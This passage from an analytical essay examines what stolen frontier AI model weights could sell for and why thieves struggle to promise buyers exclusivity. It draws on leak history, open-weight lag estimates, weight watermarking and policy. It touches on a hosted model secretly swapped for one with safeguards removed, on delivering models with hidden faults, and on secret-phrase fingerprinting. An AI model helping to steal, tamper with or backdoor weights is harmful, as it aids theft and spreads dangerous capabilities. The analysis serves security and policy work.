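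A service is also more exposed to investigators than a single sale, after which the thief can disappear. The service has to stay online, accept payments and attract new customers, any of whom could be a police officer. Pillar Security linked the campaign it studied to a single operator, whom Hackread identifies only by an online name. Unit 42 traced large numbers of fraudulent requests to the servers of resale services. Both findings show how much evidence a working service leaves, though neither amounts to an arrest.

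The model's developer could also buy access and check whether the model was its own. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model in advance to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on a suspicious service. The developer could also compare the service's answers with those of its own copy, much as Zhang and colleagues did. Retraining might make the match less clear, but the thief could not be sure it had removed every trace. A government that stole the model and sold access to it would risk exposure and a diplomatic dispute, so it has good reason to keep the model for its own use.

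Recognizing the stolen model would not disable it. An AI company can cancel a stolen key, but it can't switch off a copy of the weights on someone else's server. If the police seized that server, a thief with a backup could start again elsewhere.

While the service made money, the thief would have a reason not to sell the file, because any buyer could open a competing service. If the thief expected another $200,000 in profit and a competitor would take half of it, selling a copy would make sense only for more than $100,000. This makes a promise not to sell the file more believable than usual, but only until the thief expects to have to close the service. The thief would then have little profit left to lose, and even a low offer for the file would be worth taking.

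## What stolen frontier model weights could be sold for

As of December 2026, no sale of stolen frontier model weights has come to light, so the lowest offer a thief would accept is unknown. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report on the criminal AI trade, describes a market in stolen logins and computing power but does not mention weights. A secret sale may have happened, since neither side would want to announce it. Any price estimate is therefore an inference from what a buyer could gain.

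### Three leaks and no sale

Model weights have leaked before, but they were always given away rather than sold. In October 2022, hackers broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, and its image model was soon circulating on file-sharing networks. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a download link on a public forum. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said it was an old Mistral model leaked by an employee of a customer with early access.

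The research organisation RAND (2024) counts Meta's LLaMA, and arguably Mistral's Miqu, among the most capable models of their time to have leaked irreversibly. These leaks show how hard it is to remain one of only a few holders, though not what a buyer would have paid. Both models apparently leaked through people who had received the weights lawfully. A state that bought an exclusive copy would likewise have to trust every engineer who worked with it not to leak it.

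### Why training cost is a poor guide to price

RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The value of a stolen file to a buyer depends on the alternatives, not on these training costs, which the thief didn't pay. If a free model is just as good, the weights are worth almost nothing to the buyer.

A buyer that could train an equally good model would not pay much more for the stolen one than training would cost, except to save time. A buyer without enough chips, data or skilled researchers might pay more, because it can't train such a model at any price. To run the stolen model, it would need only computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which RAND says an attacker might infer from the weights.

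Criminals have many free alternatives to a stolen model. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safeguards removed. Anthropic found that one open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could write a working exploit for a known browser flaw in 12% of attempts. If a stolen model succeeded in 24%, a criminal could get the same number of exploits by running GLM-5.3 twice as often, so they would pay no more for the stolen model than those extra runs cost. The stolen model would be worth much more for tasks that GLM-5.3 never completes.

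Instead of buying stolen weights, a buyer could also train a model to imitate a closed model's answers, which is known as distillation. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that distillation gets around the defences companies built to protect their weights. Distillation only works if the buyer can query the model, so demand for stolen weights is likely to be strongest for unreleased models.

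### A price for four months' advantage

Suppose a state-backed AI laboratory spends $100 million a month on research. An unreleased model would let it do 20% more research with that money than the best free model would, after paying for computing power. The stolen weights would then be worth $20 million a month to it. If free models catch up six months after the theft, and the sale and installation take two months, the laboratory gets four months of use. It would therefore pay at most $80 million to be the sole holder.

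In general, the highest price is

P = g × (L − d)

where g is the monthly gain over the best free model, L is the number of months until a free model catches up, and d is the number of months lost in the sale. If the model is already no better than a free one when the laboratory receives it, the price is zero.

The gain will probably shrink before it disappears, because new free models keep coming out. If it falls steadily from $20 million a month at the time of the theft to nothing six months later, the last four months are worth only about $27 million. If the two sides also split this gain equally, the thief receives about $13 million. The risk of sanctions or of buying a fake would reduce the price further.

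A model that greatly speeds up AI research could be worth far more. Banerjee imagines one that makes a laboratory's research five times faster. If a laboratory spending $100 million a month got the equivalent of $500 million of research, it would gain $400 million a month, or $1.6 billion in four months. This estimate is probably too high, because a laboratory with too few chips can't run five times as many experiments just because it has more ideas.

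Banerjee guesses that another state might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model, but doubts that the weights are worth that much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Under the assumptions above, a price of $100 million requires a gain of $25 million a month. Banerjee also expects the only buyers to be states in the race to build advanced AI, and the need for many powerful chips further limits their number.

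### How long the advantage lasts

Recent estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models range from about two to seven months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares their scores on an index of general ability. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, when its weights came out on 4 November, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had first reached 64 days earlier. If someone had stolen Fable 5.1 on the day of its release and taken 60 days to sell it, the buyer would have been ahead of the best free model for four days.

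By 3 December, Kimi's score was 93 days behind the first closed model to reach it. That gap had grown by a day every day since Kimi's release, so it doesn't show how soon a free model will catch up with Anthropic's newest one. Past gaps are only a rough guide to how long a stolen model will stay ahead of free ones.

The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general ability since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer gap for cybersecurity, based on an Epoch index on which GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. The table applies each estimate to the laboratory that gains $20 million a month.

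| Estimate | Ability | Gap | Time left after a two-month sale | Most a sole holder would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, at Kimi's release | General | 64 days | 4 days | About $3m |
| Epoch AI, average for 2026 | General | 4 months | 2 months | $40m |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | 4 to 5 months | $80m to $100m |

Government testers disagree with Epoch about which gap is longer. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model, was similar to a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and to one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, depending on the length of the task. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

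The measured gap between open models and the frontier also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison using 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers may have prepared their models for the public questions, in which case public scores make open models, the free alternative to stolen weights, look better than they are.

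All these estimates count from when a closed model becomes public or scores well in a test. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a thief took a model three months before its release and spent two months selling it, and a free model caught up six months after the release, the buyer would have a seven-month lead. At $20 million a month, that lead would be worth $140 million. A model stolen three months after it went on sale would be worth much less, and most buyers could pay the developer for access instead.

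### What a second holder takes away

Suppose the thief also sells the model to a police agency in another country, which wants it for searching seized documents. The laboratory still gains its $80 million, because the two buyers are independent. If the agency gains as much, the two copies are worth $160 million. The thief can collect that much only if neither buyer resells. If both are willing to supply others, as in the resale model, the thief can count on only one full payment.

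A rival AI laboratory would be a competing buyer. Assume that when both laboratories have the model, each gains only $8 million a month, because some of the value came from being ahead of the other.

| Second holder | First buyer's gain | Second holder's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $80m | None | $80m |
| Police agency, from the start | $80m | $80m | $160m |
| Rival laboratory, from the start | $32m | $32m | $64m |
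| Rival laboratory, two months later | $56m | $16m | $72m |

A laboratory that expects the thief to supply its rival at the same time will offer $32 million instead of $80 million. If it expects the thief to start looking for the rival only after the first delivery, and to need two months again, it will offer up to $56 million, because it would have the model to itself for two months and share it for two more. These figures leave out any harm the laboratory would suffer if only the rival had the model. That harm could make it pay more, as with the firms that each lost 15 in the earlier example.

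Exclusivity is easier to sell because a frontier model is soon outdated. The thief has to keep the promise not to resell the weights for months instead of years, and each week spent looking for a second buyer lowers what that buyer will pay. But the thief can avoid the delay by negotiating with two laboratories at once, and neither would know about the other.

### How weights differ from exploits

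If one buyer uses a stolen exploit carelessly, it can stop working for the others. A model's developer can't disable stolen copies of the weights, so each new holder harms only its competitors.

An exploit can also stay useful longer than stolen weights. The Flash exploit that Hacking Team bought in January 2014 stayed secret for 18 months, and several generations of free models would now come out in that time. A buyer has reason to save an exploit for important targets, but to use stolen weights as much as possible before a better model is available for free. Heavy use makes the theft easier to notice, and a developer that learns of it might release its next model sooner, which would shorten the buyer's advantage.

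Old weights also have less resale value than old exploits. Criminals could still use the patched exploits in the Coruna kit on phones that hadn't been updated, but nobody has a reason to buy a stolen model once a free one does everything it does. A first buyer who wants to recover some of the price therefore has to resell while the model is still better than the free ones, which is when the buyer has the most to lose by supplying a competitor.

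### Testing a model before buying it

The inspection problem is milder for weights than for source code. A buyer can send questions to a model on the thief's server and judge the answers without receiving the file. A laboratory considering a purchase could use problems it has recently solved but never published, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. The answers give away very little of the model.

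Answering a buyer's questions is the strongest evidence that a seller has the weights when the model is unreleased. If the model is already on sale, a seller without the weights could pass the questions to the developer's service and return the answers. A model better than any on sale is harder to fake, though the seller might have secret access to the developer's internal service rather than the weights.

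Good answers are also poor evidence that nobody has tampered with the model. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes an attack on Prime Intellect, which sells access to open models. In November 2026 an intruder replaced one of these models with a copy that refused almost nothing. The company tested the copy on two measures of ability and found the same scores as before. A thief, or a police agency posing as one, could similarly deliver a model with a hidden fault. After delivery, the buyer can check that the file gives the same answers as the model on the server, but both could have the same fault.

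### Theft to order

A state can avoid relying on an anonymous seller by having its own intelligence service steal the model. It can pay the officers involved for years and imprison them if they sell a copy, which gives it better assurance against resale than any contract between strangers.

RAND, which interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, says discussions of commercial security often leave out high-priority state operations, and argues that AI companies need to consider them. RAND also describes a motive for theft that doesn't depend on resale, which is to use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. A state with this motive doesn't need a buyer to pay extra for exclusive access.

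Ordering a theft still doesn't guarantee exclusivity, because the developer keeps the original and other states can steal the same file. If three other states each have an independent 20% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one does is about 49%. If a state hires criminals instead of using its own officers, they can keep a copy and sell it to someone else. The case of Peter Williams, who had once worked for an intelligence agency, shows that insiders can be tempted to sell too.

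### Buyers with a reason to keep quiet

A thief might trust a buyer not to resell the model if the buyer benefits from secrecy. A state laboratory that resold a stolen model, for example, would help a competitor and give someone else evidence of a theft that could cause a diplomatic dispute. The thief can therefore charge such a buyer more and worry less that it will undercut later sales.

But the buyer's silence doesn't stop the thief from selling the weights again. It even helps a thief who does, because two states that both hide their purchases will struggle to discover that they bought the same thing. If one does find out, it can't complain publicly without admitting its own purchase.

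The laboratory's reason to keep quiet can also weaken. For example, if it has a better model of its own after two months, it may be willing to trade the stolen one to an ally, even though the thief might still have hoped to sell that ally a copy.

### Support and later versions

Operation Zero agreed to pay Williams for updates as well as files. A thief selling weights could likewise offer to help run the model or promise the next version. If the laboratory buying the weights would pay another $80 million for that version, the thief has a reason not to anger it by also selling to its rival.

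Support from the seller is less valuable for weights than for exploits. No outside software update can break a model that runs on the buyer's own machines, so a laboratory that buys a resold copy can keep using it without the thief. The thief may also not be able to offer much help. According to Banerjee, weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how its developer built it. An engineer who worked on the model would know more than a hacker who copied the file, but would also be easier for investigators to identify.

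The thief can keep the promise of a later version only by stealing again. Banerjee thinks an attacker might have only one chance, because the developer would probably tighten its security after the first theft. If the thief has a 10% chance of getting the next model, the expected income from another $80 million sale is $8 million. That is half of what the rival laboratory would pay for a copy of the current model after two months, so the thief would earn more by selling to the rival.

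### Marks that trace a leaked copy

Developers can hide a mark in a model's weights that can show where a leaked copy came from. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* by writing a 128-bit message into one layer of a language model, slightly changing weights at randomly chosen places. The message can record when and where that copy was stored, such as in a particular data centre or on a particular server. Someone who knows the places can read the message, and the model works as before.

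Marking the layer took a tenth of a second on one chip. Brown and colleagues then trained the marked model further, as a thief might to change its behaviour. Fewer than 3% of the stored bits flipped, and the team recovered the whole message using an error-correcting code, which adds spare bits for repairing damage. They did not test whether a deliberate attempt to remove the mark would succeed.

A developer could use such a mark to learn which server a thief had copied the file from, and perhaps to prove ownership in court. The developer would first have to obtain the stolen file, because it can't detect this kind of mark in the answers of a model running on someone else's server. A mark also doesn't let the developer recover copies. People could still download the leaked Mistral model, even though Mensch said it carried a watermark.

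In principle, a thief could put a different mark in each buyer's copy to find out who had resold it. The risk of being caught might deter a buyer that hoped for later versions, but the thief could not sue one that resold anyway. The mark would also be weak evidence to anyone else, since the thief knows how to make it and could put one buyer's mark in a copy sold to another. Nor would it stop the thief from selling the weights again, which is what worries the buyer most. The buyer might prove that a rival's copy came from the same theft, but by then it would already have lost its advantage.

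### What weak exclusivity means for policy

The commitment problem helps defenders by reducing what a thief can expect to earn. Suppose an attempt to steal a model costs $14 million and succeeds one time in five. If the thief could sell the model exclusively for $80 million, the expected income would be $16 million, enough to justify the attempt. If two rival laboratories each expect the other to get a copy and will pay only $32 million, the expected income falls to $12.8 million, and the thief would have no financial reason to try.

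On this view, governments should do nothing to make criminals' promises more believable, and might try to make them less believable. Police could pose as sellers or publicise cases in which thieves cheated their buyers. Better security also discourages theft by making an attempt more expensive. Free models reduce the reward, because each month they take off the gap in the example lowers the highest price by $20 million. But releasing a dangerous model to make theft less profitable would give everyone the abilities that theft would have given to a few people.

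Once a theft has succeeded, though, a thief who can't get a high price for one copy has more reason to sell several, and buyers who expect resale have less reason to hold back their own copies. For example, a small state that would gain $2 million from the model would never finance a $14 million theft attempt, but it might buy a third or fourth copy for $500,000. If the main danger comes from the number of holders, a single buyer who paid $80 million and kept the file secret could be less dangerous than ten who paid very little, although a single hostile state may do more damage than all ten.

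*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) gives a more general version of this argument. In its framework, each actor compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of getting it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth having, and governments have more of them to watch. Sytsma focuses mainly on costs falling through better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge, but cheap resale of stolen weights would have the same effect much faster.

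Weak exclusivity does even less to deter a state that steals for its own use. The laboratory's $80 million gain comes from using the model, so it doesn't matter whether anyone would believe its promises. The state could be more eager to steal the model if it fears a rival will too, because it would rather share the advantage than be the only one without it. Measures against the criminal market do almost nothing to reduce this threat.

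On both readings, preventing the first theft therefore matters more than disrupting later sales. But if free models are four to seven months behind, keeping the weights secret delays others' access to similar abilities by only about that long. Sytsma argues that governments should use such delays to build defences and to control the other things someone needs to cause harm with an AI capability. Someone might learn from a model how to make a biological weapon, for example, but would still need materials and a laboratory, which can't be copied like a file.
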